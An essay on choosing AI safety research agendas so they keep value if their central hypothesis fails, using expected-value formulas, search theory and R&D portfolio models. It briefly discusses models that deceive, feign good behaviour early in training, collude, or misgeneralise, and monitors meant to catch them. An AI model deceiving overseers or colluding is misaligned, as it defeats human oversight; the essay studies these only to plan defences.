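# Designing AI safety research so that it keeps its value if its main hypothesis fails

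## What is a central bet, and what can remain when it fails?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Many definitions also include an AI's goals and values. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) notes that scientists do not yet know what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, so most current work deals only with behaviour. Much of the work also concerns systems that nobody has built yet. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, calls this an "evidence dilemma", because researchers have to prepare a safeguard before they have clear evidence of the capability it guards against. They therefore start from guesses, such as that the next systems will resemble the present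 ones or that people can learn to read a network's inner workings, and may spend years on work that depends on such a guess.

An agenda is a programme of research projects organised around one hypothesis about how to solve a problem. Its central bet is the hypothesis that must hold for the agenda to reach its stated goal. For example, many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and in chain-of-thought monitoring a person or another model reads that reasoning to catch misbehaviour early. According to Arb Research's third annual review of technical AI safety (2025), the central bet of this agenda is that the written reasoning accurately reflects the model's actual reasoning and will continue to do so under the pressure of training.

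A byproduct is anything an agenda produces besides its stated goal, such as a collection of reasoning transcripts in which people have marked misbehaviour. Residual value is what the byproducts are worth if the central bet fails, beyond what would have existed anyway. Suppose written reasoning turns out to be a poor guide to what models do. The transcripts might still help someone train a monitor on models' actions. But if another laboratory would have released a similar collection two months later, the residual value is only two months of earlier access. A portfolio is a set of agendas that a funder, laboratory or field chooses together. For example, a foundation that pays for both chain-of-thought monitoring and research on models' internal states has a portfolio of two.

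Real agendas are messier than this. Arb Research sorted the field into about 70 of them, and its *Methodology* page describes a range from Anthropic's closely coordinated work on circuits inside networks to "iterative alignment", the enormous, leaderless effort to improve models by adjusting them in response to their output. The review lists about a dozen assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that AI progress is fairly smooth and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. A bet like that depends on several assumptions at once, and it is not obvious which would have to prove false before anyone said the agenda had failed.

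Agendas do end, though. An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, says that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years, and the current edition has a "Graveyard" for inactive work. This turnover is weak evidence of failure, since agendas also merge and change names, and the editors redraw their categories every year.

### Five ways to fail

A research agenda's central bet includes everything that must be true for it to reach its stated goal. The technical hypothesis must be correct, the team must last long enough to produce the result, and the result must arrive in time, still be needed, and be used. Descriptions of agendas tend to mention only the technical hypothesis.

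The most obvious way a central bet can fail is that its hypothesis is false. Several interpretability teams, which try to explain what a network does from its internal workings, have already moved away from the hope of reverse-engineering whole networks. Shah and colleagues are unusually explicit about this risk. Their plan assumes that developers will keep building advanced AI within the current paradigm of learning and search with growing amounts of computation and data. If a new paradigm takes over, they write, many of their plans will no longer be appropriate and they will have to "fundamentally reconsider" the approach. If progress within the current paradigm stalls, much of their research also loses its relevance, but they expect to fail "relatively gracefully" because the danger they were preparing for also recedes.

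Progress elsewhere can also make an agenda unnecessary even if its hypothesis is true. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), for example, AI agents doing research reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 people with experience in the field. A team whose agenda was to fix one of those ten by hand would have reason to stop. The result covers only failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, so it is much weaker evidence about agendas on open-ended questions, which have no score to improve.

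Research can also lose its value by arriving too late. Shah and colleagues compare approaches that might give general theoretical guarantees with rougher, empirical ones, and doubt that the former will be ready in time. They find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies train models now. A proof finished in 2035, even a correct one, may come after the decisions it was meant to inform.

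A sound result can also go unused. Casper and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to adopt them. They consider the science on AI-generated sexual abuse imagery comparatively mature; the obstacles are standardisation, adoption and the ease with which people remove safeguards. A common reason that methods go unused is the "safety tax", the money or performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares alignment methods by the ways in which each can fail. The two with the fewest are Scientist AI, a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not act, and iterated distillation and amplification, in which a model repeatedly learns to imitate what a person could do with the help of several copies of it.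 Both have a high safety tax, which private laboratories are unlikely to accept for fear of falling behind.

Last, the money or the host organisation can disappear. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in 2023 to work out how to align systems more capable than people, and dissolved it in 2024. Arb Research found no named successor at the end of 2025, and its review lists Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, among Anthropic's researchers. A funder can also change its mind partway, as ARIA, a British public research agency, did with its work on AI safety. These failures leave the technical question open because nobody finished the test.

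One of these causes can lead to another. Developers may ignore a safeguard for two years because it is slow, and by the time somebody has made it fast, they may have moved on to models it does not fit. Identifying the most likely of the five for a given agenda still helps, because they destroy different parts of the work's value.

### Five kinds of byproduct

Take an invented case. Eight people at a small company set out to build a lie detector for language models. As a model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and the team wants a small program that reads these and raises a flag when the model states something it "knows" to be false. Their central bet is that models represent lying in one consistent way, so that a detector which has learned from simple lies will also catch complicated ones. Along the way they produce five other things:

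- a tool: software that records activations from any openly available model
- a dataset: 20,000 conversations, with a label on each for whether the model lied
- a concept: a workable distinction between a model that is mistaken, one that repeats a user's mistake to please, and one that deceives
- a negative result: a careful demonstration that detectors which work on simple lies miss complicated ones
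- people: four junior researchers who have learned to run such experiments.

| What goes wrong | What stays useful | What loses its use |
|---|---|---|
| Models represent lies in many unrelated ways | The dataset, for testing detectors that read only the text; the negative result | The detectors |
| AI agents can build a good detector for any new model in a day | The dataset, if the labels took human judgement | The software, since the agents write their own |
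| The detector works, but developers have changed to a different kind of network | The distinction between error, flattery and deceit; the people | The software; the dataset too, if new models lie differently |
| Developers will not pay to run the detector, or to let outsiders read activations | The dataset, which outside testers can use without that access | The software, for everyone outside those companies |
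| The company closes in its second year | The people, and whatever they have published | An unpublished dataset on the company's servers; the negative result, which nobody finished |

The dataset is undamaged if the hypothesis is false, but it may be lost entirely if the company closes. A closure would mostly be an inconvenience for the four junior researchers, provided another employer wants to hire them. So the claim that "the dataset has residual value" is incomplete without saying which failure is meant.

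Each kind also has its own weakness. Tools depend on the systems they attach to. Arb Research describes a small agenda that assumes present methods for reading and steering networks will not transfer if later AI runs on a different substrate, such as brain-like hardware. Datasets age because tasks that separate good models from bad ones become easy for all of them. For this reason, the tests in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* already have to be selected afresh for each model. Concepts are easy to carry from one project to the next, but it is hard to show afterwards that they made a difference. Negative results are useful only if the experiment was good enough to count against the hypothesis. If the team may have trained its detectors badly, the next team learns very little. People can take at least part of each of the other four with them, but they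 would have learned something in another job too, so only the difference should be credited to the agenda.

### What residual value leaves out

A team can easily confuse residual value with partial success. If the team hoped to catch 95% of lies and catches 60%, it has achieved a weaker version of its stated goal, and the result should count toward that goal. A team that also lists the 60% detector as a byproduct counts it twice and makes its agenda look safer than it is. One way to avoid this is to imagine that the detector does not work at all and ask who would still want something the team has made.

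Lucky discoveries also need to be distinguished from the byproducts a plan can count. While labelling conversations, one of the eight might notice an oddity in how models handle dates that leads to an important discovery about memory. That would be a real benefit of the agenda, but no plan could have aimed at it. Almost any active group has some chance of such a find, so the possibility gives a funder little reason to prefer one proposal to another. A plan can count a byproduct if someone can describe it in advance, at least by kind, and identify a likely user. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since a team that publishes its raw data makes it more likely that a stranger will find something in it.

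### "Productive mistakes" and the replies

In *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*, Shimi (2022), writing for Conjecture, then a new alignment start-up, made an early argument in alignment that failed ideas can move a field forward. He would not bet on any alignment proposal of the time but thought the field was making progress. He explained this with historical examples. Copernicus's system at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's, and computer science grew out of a dispute about the foundations of mathematics. The title adapts the mathematician Goro Shimura's remark that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's last theorem by way of the conjecture the two had formulated.

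Shimi then gave, for each of seven active agendas, a doubt about the approach and something he valued regardless. He disagreed with the Alignment Research Center's framing of the problem of getting a model to report what it knows, and with every proposed solution, but thought the attempts to solve it or to show why it was impossible had been productive. He was not convinced that anyone would build brain-like AI before other kinds, but credited Steve Byrnes, who works on that possibility, with a reliable way to bring results from neuroscience into alignment. Nearly all the benefits he listed are concepts. He also wanted many different sorts of researchers, because he thought any one angle on a problem yields less and less new evidence.

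The history is suggestive, but Shimi chose the examples from ideas that worked out. One commenter on *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* suspected that many worthless ideas had also looked worthless from the start, and asked whether the ideas that later succeeded had shared any feature that people could have recognised at the time. The commenter also pointed out that a historian can count an idea as a success if it solved any important problem, whereas alignment researchers need ideas that help with one particular problem. That standard for residual value is demanding, but fair for a funder whose purpose is to reduce the risk from AI.

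Conjecture soon tried something close to the essay's advice. Its incubator, Refine, was meant to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and Shimi reported on its first group of five in *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022). He scored it zero out of five against that target, but he also listed other results: about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a wide set of contacts, better working habits, and a deeper grasp of the alignment problem among the participants. All five said that the programme had been more useful than what they would have done instead. That is the right comparison for judging residual value, though the five were assessing their own experience and some already worked in alignment. Shimi was pleased with these outcomes but planned no second group, partly because other programmes were by then training new researchers well.

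Another commenter complained that the essay left out the possibility that alignment cannot be solved. Some famous open problems turned out to be unsolvable. Mathematicians proved that no general formula in radicals solves equations of the fifth degree, and Gödel proved that no consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic can also be complete. The commenter argued that these results were valuable because people then knew to stop and do something else, and that a community that assumes its problem is solvable should therefore have at least a few members trying to prove that it isn't. A third participant correctly objected that nobody had such proofs against the agendas Shimi had discussed. Shimi himself was open to impossibility arguments.

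Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, has since made a fuller case, based partly on results about computation. Deciding whether a simple feed-forward network has a given alignment property on every possible input is NP-hard, meaning that no known method stays fast as the network grows. For systems that can run any program, the question is undecidable, so no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Großmann notes that these are worst-case results, and that people can still solve narrow, well-specified problems under restricted conditions. For instance, a developer might design a system to be easy to check. The results count against an agenda whose central bet is a general certificate of alignment for any system in any setting, but they have little bearing on one that seeks guarantees for a restricted design. The next team would have learned much less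 from a single failed attempt at a certificate, because they could always attribute the failure to the method.

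## How much should the value left after failure count in choosing an agenda?

The expected value of an agenda is what it is worth if it succeeds plus what it is worth if it fails, each weighted by its probability, minus the cost:

V = pS + (1 − p)R − C

An agenda's expected value is pS + (1 − p)R − C, where p is the chance that the central bet succeeds, S the value of success, R the residual value if it fails, and C the cost. Take an agenda with a 10% chance of a success worth 100, byproducts worth 2 if it fails, and a cost of 6. Its expected value is 10 + 1.8 − 6 = 5.8, and about 15% of the expected return before costs comes from the cases where it fails. Because failure is nine times as likely as success, the two outcomes would contribute equally to that return if R were a ninth of S. At p = 1%, R would need to be only a ninety-ninth of S. Residual value therefore deserves most attention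 in long shots. Supporters of hits-based giving, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few enormous successes, would reply that S can be thousands of times larger than R.

R counts only the value that remains if the agenda fails, which is easy to forget when listing an agenda's benefits. Suppose the lie-detector company also writes software that runs its detector very quickly on long conversations. That software might be worth 10 if the detector works, but it has little use if the detector doesn't, so its R is close to zero and its value belongs in S. Someone who enters the 10 as R, with p at 10%, credits the agenda with 9 units of value it doesn't have. R is also an average over the different ways of failing. If the company's dataset is worth 3 when the hypothesis is false and nothing when the company closes, and closure accounts for a third of failures, then R is 2.

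### A common unit

The sum makes sense only if R and S are in the same unit. If the goal is to avert a catastrophe, S is the reduction in the probability of that catastrophe, and byproducts count only to the extent that they help something else avert it. A dataset that no safety team needs has an R of zero, even if it has 3,000 citations. R is negative if a tool does more to speed up the development of dangerous systems than to make them safe.

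One such unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* uses three simple models to estimate how many microdooms one career averts, and gets 10, 49 and 286. The results differ almost entirely because of the models' assumptions. The estimate of 286 comes from dividing an assumed 10-percentage-point reduction in risk among the 350 people then in the field. The estimate of 10 comes from assuming the same reduction, but only once the field has grown to 10,000 people.

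In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates the impact of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he has rejoined as executive director to look for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave and use them to detect and correct misalignment. He puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at about 10%. Including some smaller routes to impact, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 19.6%, which is 4,000 microdooms if takeover counts as an existential catastrophe.

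If success removed the whole 20% risk and could not happen without this work, a 10% chance of success would reduce the risk by 2 percentage points. Christiano's estimate of 0.4 points is a fifth of that, which fits his more modest premises that success would cut the risk "by a lot" and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely. He does not separate the smaller routes from the main one, so his estimate gives the agenda's total value before costs but not how much of that value would remain if the main route failed.

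### How much must the byproducts add?

Careful byproducts take time that a team could have spent on its main bet. Let q be the chance that some other agenda solves the problem given that this one has failed. (Agendas that share an assumption tend to fail together, so q may be well below the others' chance of success taken alone.) Suppose the team can make byproducts that raise q by x, but only by giving up d of its own chance of success. If it puts everything into the main bet, the chance that somebody solves the problem is

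p + (1 − p)q

and if it makes the byproducts, the chance is

(p − d) + (1 − p + d)(q + x).

The team loses d. It gets dq back, because others will solve the problem in some of the extra cases where it fails. It also gains x in every case where it fails, and those now have a total probability of 1 − p + d. So the byproducts are worth making when

x > d(1 − q) / (1 − p + d).

With p = 10%, d = 1 point and q = 20%, the net loss is 0.8 points. The team fails 91% of the time, so the byproducts must raise the others' chance of solving the problem by about 0.9 points to offset that loss. In the first formula, S corresponds to 1 − q, since the others might have solved the problem anyway, and R corresponds to x.

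| Own chance of success (p) | Chance given up (d) | Others' chance (q) | Byproducts must add (x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 20% | 0.88 points |
| 2% | 1 point | 20% | 0.81 points |
| 50% | 1 point | 20% | 1.57 points |
| 90% | 1 point | 20% | 7.27 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 20% | 4.21 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 0% | 1.10 points |
| 10% | 1 point | 80% | 0.22 points |

For a long shot, the exact value of p hardly matters. For an agenda that will probably succeed, the requirement is high because the byproducts are needed only if it fails. The requirement rises almost in proportion to d. It falls as q rises, but that doesn't necessarily make it easier to meet, since an agenda with an 80% chance of success also has less room for improvement. Dividing both sides by 1 − q shows that in the 10% example the byproducts must remove about 1.1% of the others' remaining chance of failure,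 whatever q is.

The size of d depends on how quickly the returns to extra work on the main bet diminish. Owen Cotton-Barratt's posts on problems of unknown difficulty, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, use a model in which each doubling of total effort adds the same amount to the chance of success. One set of numbers in the posts is for someone who expects at least an even chance of a solution before total research reaches a thousand times the amount done so far. With those numbers, a team that is alone in testing its hypothesis loses about 0.7 points if it diverts a tenth of all the effort spent on it. If p is 10% and q is 20%, its byproducts must add about 0.6 points to make up for that. A team whose success depends on one long experiment might lose far more by diverting a tenth of its effort, because nine-tenths of the experiment may be useless.

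Partial success can raise or lower how much the byproducts must add. Suppose that the successes the team gives up become half-successes, such as a detector that catches half of all lies, and that the field still solves the problem in 60% of those cases. Each lost success then lowers the chance of solving the problem by 40 percentage points instead of 80. If the byproducts help only after complete failure, they need to add 0.44 points. Suppose instead that the agenda had a 30% chance of partial success from the start, and that the lost successes become complete failures. The byproducts must then add 1.3 points, because there are fewer complete failures in which they can help.

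### What others would have built anyway

Residual value already excludes what would have existed anyway, so x and S must exclude it too. Cotton-Barratt counts only the benefit of having a solution sooner, and uses nuclear fusion as an example. He assumes that the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, that a working reactor would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time cumulative spending reaches 100 times its current total. His approximation multiplies the benefit by the chance of success, then divides by annual spending and by the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6. This makes each extra dollar worth about $22.

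That model assumes that other funders do not react. In practice, a promising result may attract their money, or they may decide that others are handling the problem and stop funding it. The model also assumes a steady stream of benefits, but a safety byproduct may be useful only if it arrives in time. Suppose the company's labelled conversations would raise q by 2 points, more than the 0.88 it needs. If there is a 70% chance that another laboratory would release something equivalent before anyone needed it, the dataset adds only 0.6 points on average, and the company should have kept working on its detector.

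The correction can also favour byproducts. The break-even condition uses a single q for all failures. But in the cases the team gives up, its hypothesis may well have been true, and another group might have shown it. If others would solve the problem in half of those cases, the team loses 0.5 points instead of 0.8, and the byproducts need to add only 0.55.

The history of science has many examples of people making the same discovery independently. Wentworth (2024), in *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, suggests that researchers who want a large counterfactual impact should study discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Such cases are easier to identify in hindsight than to predict when funding research. According to a reply to *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research*, in an online question session with Christiano, nobody would deploy the algorithms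 of the time directly, and others would probably have developed any effective one later. The algorithms were useful mainly for speeding up the development of later ones and for giving people practice. If that is right, most of the value of early alignment work was in its byproducts even when the work succeeded.

AI agents make the correction larger because they make things cheaper to build later. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight fixed problems in AI research. Each participant chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computation as the best human attempt to reach the same score, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost. The problems all had quick feedback and an automatic score. A team should therefore heavily discount a byproduct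 that can be developed under those conditions, such as a well-tuned training recipe, since another group may soon be able to produce it very cheaply. The result is weaker evidence for discounting the distinction between error, flattery and deceit, because the benchmark supplied the problems and did not test whether a model can choose a good one.

### Which agenda to try first

A funder who can try several agendas in turn also has to choose the order, and the one with the highest expected value is not always the best to start with. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this problem. An agent called Pandora has several closed boxes. Each costs something to open and contains an uncertain prize, and she can keep only the best prize she finds. For each box she calculates a reservation value z, the sure prize that would leave her indifferent between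 taking it and paying to open the box. If w is the uncertain prize and there is no delay in learning what it is, z solves

C = E[max(w − z, 0)].

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the prize exceeds z, counted as zero when the prize is smaller than z. Pandora should open the boxes in descending order of z and stop when she holds a prize larger than the z of every box still closed. She can calculate each z without knowing anything about the other boxes.

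In Weitzman's example, a company wants a cheaper way to make a product and can develop two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and is equally likely to save 100 or 55. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, developing only alpha is worth 55.5 and developing only omega is worth 19.7. Yet the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha, because the company can develop alpha if omega fails and skip it if omega succeeds.

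If a box contains S with probability p and nothing otherwise, and opening it costs C, its reservation value is z = S − C/p. The effect of residual value on the order in which agendas are tried depends on what happens to the byproducts when a different agenda succeeds. Suppose the agenda from the first example, which has a 10% chance of yielding 100 at a cost of 6, has a rival with a 20% chance of yielding 100 at a cost of 10. Without byproducts, their reservation values are 40 and 50, so the rival goes first.

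Suppose the long shot leaves a dataset worth 2 when it fails. If the dataset becomes useless once any agenda solves the problem, it is like a small prize that a larger one replaces, and the long shot's z is still 40. Weitzman shows that outcomes below z never affect the order, because the only reason to open a box now instead of later is the chance of a prize good enough to end the search. The dataset makes the whole plan more valuable but doesn't move the long shot earlier in the order. If the dataset keeps its value whichever agenda wins, it works like a discount on the long shot's cost, a case Weitzman mentions in a footnote. The long shot's z is then V/p, or 58, so it goes first.

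A byproduct that raises a rival agenda's chance of success is a somewhat different case, because it is useless to the rival if the rival has already had its turn. Without byproducts, starting with the rival is worth 13.2 and starting with the long shot 13.0. If the long shot's failure would raise the rival's chance by even a quarter of a percentage point, from 20% to 20.25%, the long shot should go first. Such a small increase is enough because the two orders were nearly tied, but in general, work that helps later work has a reason to come early. Weitzman thought it plausible that boxes which reveal something about the others deserve priority, but saw no simple rule for it. Olszewski and Weber note in *A More General Pandora Rule?* that Weitzman's rule also does not cover payoffs that depend on all the prizes found, and they look for a more general rule. Byproducts that add up across agendas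 would be such a case.

AI safety also differs from Pandora's problem in that agendas run at the same time, funders can often stop one partway, and there may be a deadline. Weitzman writes that a binding deadline shifts the best choice towards less risky boxes, and a company with time for only one technology should choose alpha. But z falls with the time it takes to learn the result, which favours bets that fail quickly. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. That is a reason to try it early even at a 10% chance of success.

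### The inputs nobody can estimate well

All of this depends on numbers that researchers mostly have to guess. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced safety researchers which of two research proposals was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements, and the test kept only judgements they held with strong confidence. Even so, their estimated agreement was 77%, where chance would give 50%. The best AI model agreed with them 60% of the time. Agreement may also overstate how good these judgements are, because experts can share a mistake. In management research, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, had eleven leading models sort research pitches into four tiers of quality. The models scored 31% on average, against 25% for guessing.

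People who cannot reliably rank two proposals cannot tell a 10% chance of success from a 9% chance. Published guesses differ by far more than that. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026) gives the whole field a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% in its low estimate and a 50% chance of cutting it by 5% in its middle estimate, so the expected reductions differ by a factor of 250. The hardest inputs to estimate are probably q and x, because nobody will ever observe how likely the rest of the field was to succeed without a particular dataset.

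The break-even condition depends less on the agenda's chance of success than V does. Two people who put that chance at 2% and 20% disagree tenfold about the value of the main bet, but with d at 1 point and q at 20%, the byproducts would need to add 0.81 points by the first estimate and 0.99 by the second. The two can therefore agree on whether to make the dataset without settling whether the agenda will work. They need to compare how much a month's work on the dataset would help everyone else with how much the same month would help the detector. That comparison is still a guess, but people can partly check it. The company can ask other teams before it starts whether they would use the dataset, and it can record how long the labelling takes.

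## When do several agendas protect against the failure of one?

When an agenda fails, the chance that another will solve the problem depends on how much the remaining agendas have in common with the failed one. Suppose a foundation funds five agendas on the same problem, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one is no evidence about the others, the probability that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 41%.

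Now suppose all five assume that future AI systems will be neural networks much like today's. If this assumption is false, which has a 50% chance, all five fail together. If it is true, each independently has a 20% chance of success. Each agenda still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8⁵), or 34%. Adding more agendas that share the assumption would not help much. Twenty of them would have a 49% chance of at least one success, compared with 88% for twenty independent agendas, and no number of them could raise the chance above 50%.

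An agenda that does not need the assumption can therefore be worth funding even if it looks weaker. Once the foundation has funded four agendas that share the assumption, a fifth such agenda adds 4.1 percentage points to the chance that at least one succeeds. An independent agenda would add as much even if its own chance of success were only 5.8%.

The five agendas average 0.5 successes whether or not they share an assumption. If they addressed five separate problems and their benefits added up, choosing agendas that fail independently would not raise the foundation's expected benefit, though it might prefer the steadier results. Independence helps here because the foundation needs only one solution. When several agendas succeed together, the extra solutions are not needed, and because the average is fixed, more successes in those cases mean more cases in which every agenda fails.

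How widely to spread a fixed budget also depends on how much extra money improves a single agenda's chance of success. Suppose each of the five agendas costs $1 million. If giving one agenda the whole $5 million would raise its chance to 50%, the foundation should concentrate the money, because the chance that at least one of five small agendas succeeds is only 41%. If the extra $4 million would raise the chance only to 20%, because the most promising experiments come first, the foundation should spread the money. Such diminishing returns favour spreading even when benefits add up, since five small agendas produce 0.5 successes on average and one large agenda produces 0.2. If returns are constant and benefits add up, every division of the money has the same expected value.

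Agendas can also share a cause of failure that nobody considered when choosing them. *Probabilistic Modeling of Venture Capital Portfolio Outliers* (Sakamoto, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a fund with 40 start-ups, each with a 4% chance of becoming an enormous success. The chance that none does is 19.6% if the start-ups are independent and 32.4% if their fortunes depend partly on their sector. Spreading the fund evenly over five sectors reduces the latter to 29.2%, but the chance for the same spread-out fund is 32.5% once the model also includes links through region and type of founder. The sizes are only illustrative, because the strength of the links was set by analogy with bank loans. Similarly, a foundation could fund five different methods but overlook that the laboratories using them all depend on one donor.

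### Three models of parallel research

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run at once. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, describes an example from Nelson's 1961 article. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several possible designs, each with a 40% chance of being good. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build, and test flights then show whether the design is good or poor. Finishing a good design requires another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one requires another $100 million and 50 months. If the Air Force builds several prototypes, it finishes only one design, choosing a good one if available.

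| Plan | Expected cost | Expected time | Cost if each month's delay costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

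Building two prototypes is both quicker and cheaper than building one, because the second costs $10 million but often saves the Air Force from finishing a poor design. Nelson found that three prototypes are best when each month of delay costs $1 million. The last row reflects Scherer's objection that Nelson compared only plans that build prototypes simultaneously. Building them in turn is slower but cheaper, and on these numbers it beats every simultaneous plan if a month's delay costs less than about $0.5 million. Scherer had also argued in earlier work that trying projects in turn becomes more attractive when one project's results improve the next, and that running them in parallel does when teams can learn from each other during the work.

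Nelson's result depends on a cheap test that reliably identifies the good design. He recommends parallel projects most clearly when the Air Force seeks a large advance, doesn't know which approach is best, and can build prototypes for a small part of the system's total cost. Alignment research meets the first two conditions, but it often lacks a test comparable to a test flight, particularly for methods meant to control systems that nobody has built. Without such a test, a funder may have to support several agendas for much longer before dropping any. The Manhattan Project did this at great expense. According to Scherer, US officials at first supported five ways of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four into production. The apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Centrifuge separation, one of the two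 favourites in December 1941, proved intractable, and officials cancelled its plant less than a year later.

The Air Force could consider overlap when choosing its projects, but researchers usually choose their own. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two competing teams. Each picks a project from a range, and more similar projects are more likely to succeed or fail together. Unusual projects cost more. Society uses only the better result, and the team that produced it receives the whole reward. If a team chooses a project less like its rival's, the rival is more likely to succeed when that team fails. This benefits society but not the team, so both teams choose projects that are too similar.

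The model assumes that only the best result has value and that the team that produces it gets all the reward. The assumption about reward is roughly right where researchers compete for credit, since the second team to make a discovery gets little. The assumption about value suits a search for one solution better than it suits safeguards that developers can use together, because a second safeguard is useful even if the first one works. Dasgupta and Maskin also hold the number of teams fixed, and they note that a single project is best if returns to scale are strong enough to outweigh the benefit of variety.

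Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows where that balance lies. In his philosophical fable, N chemists want to know the structure of a molecule and can use either of two methods. If n of them use method 1, it succeeds with probability

p₁(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p₁ is its chance with unlimited effort and k measures how quickly effort pays off. Method 2 has the same form with a lower limit, p₂. Kitcher assumes for simplicity that the two methods cannot both succeed. The community then has the best chance of an answer when the number using method 1 is

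n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

or when everyone uses it, if this comes to more than N. For instance, let p₁ be 60%, p₂ 30%, k 0.1 and N 20. The best division puts 13 or 14 chemists on method 1 and gives a 59% chance of an answer, compared with 52% if all 20 use it. With only six chemists, nobody should use method 2.

Yet if every chemist picks the better method, all 20 will choose method 1. Kitcher suggests that ambition can partly correct this. If the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer, a chemist may prefer the weaker method because it is less crowded. In the example, two of the 20 would switch, which raises the chance of an answer to 56%. So competition for credit gives more variety here than if every chemist chose the better method, but less than a planner would want, which is consistent with Dasgupta and Maskin's result.

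Kitcher also considers methods that need a critical mass, where the first few people achieve little and progress then speeds up. If each method can absorb the whole workforce before reaching its full potential, everyone should work on the better one. Ambition can also fail to draw researchers to a neglected method, because one person who switches cannot get it going, although a laboratory director who moves a whole group can. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) models an investor choosing between two technologies that become cheaper as people produce more of them. When this learning is strong, investing mainly in either technology can be better than an even split, and a small change in the model's inputs can change which one is better to back. If an agenda needs a critical mass, a funder could therefore do worse by splitting money between it and an alternative than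 by concentrating on the wrong one.

Kitcher's model assumes that chemists know each method's chance of success and can recognise a correct answer. *Division of Cognitive Labor*, a project description that criticises the model, drops the first assumption and treats research approaches as points on a landscape whose height scientists learn only by exploring. The second assumption is a bigger problem for alignment, because if five agendas each produce a method and nobody can tell which one works, having a good one among them may not help.

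### What alignment techniques have in common

Developers often plan to use several safeguards together, so that one catches what another misses. Leonard Dung and Florian Mai, in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much this protection depends on the safeguards failing independently. If ten safeguards each failed 10% of the time and their failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion. If their failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, and nine of them would add no protection.

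Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques. Two of them, Scientist AI and iterated amplification, are the ones with a high safety tax. The other five are:

- reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people rate highly
- reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which another model does the rating according to written principles
- weak-to-strong generalisation, which trains a capable model on the judgements of a less capable supervisor
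- debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge
- representation engineering, which finds and adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.

They then ask whether each technique might fail under seven conditions: developers will not accept the safety tax; AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly; models learn early in training to feign good behaviour; AIs collude; narrow training on something bad, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave widely (emergent misalignment); judging work is not much easier than doing it; or models extend their alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways. In the table, × means the technique may fail under the condition, and ? means the answer is unclear.

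| Technique | Safety tax | Capability | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to judge | Bad generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | | × | × | | × | × | × |
| RLAIF | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Weak-to-strong | | × | × | × | × | × | × |
| Debate | ? | × | | × | × | × | × |
| Representation engineering | | | × | | | | × |
| Scientist AI | × | ? | | ? | | | |
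| Iterated amplification | × | | | | | | × |

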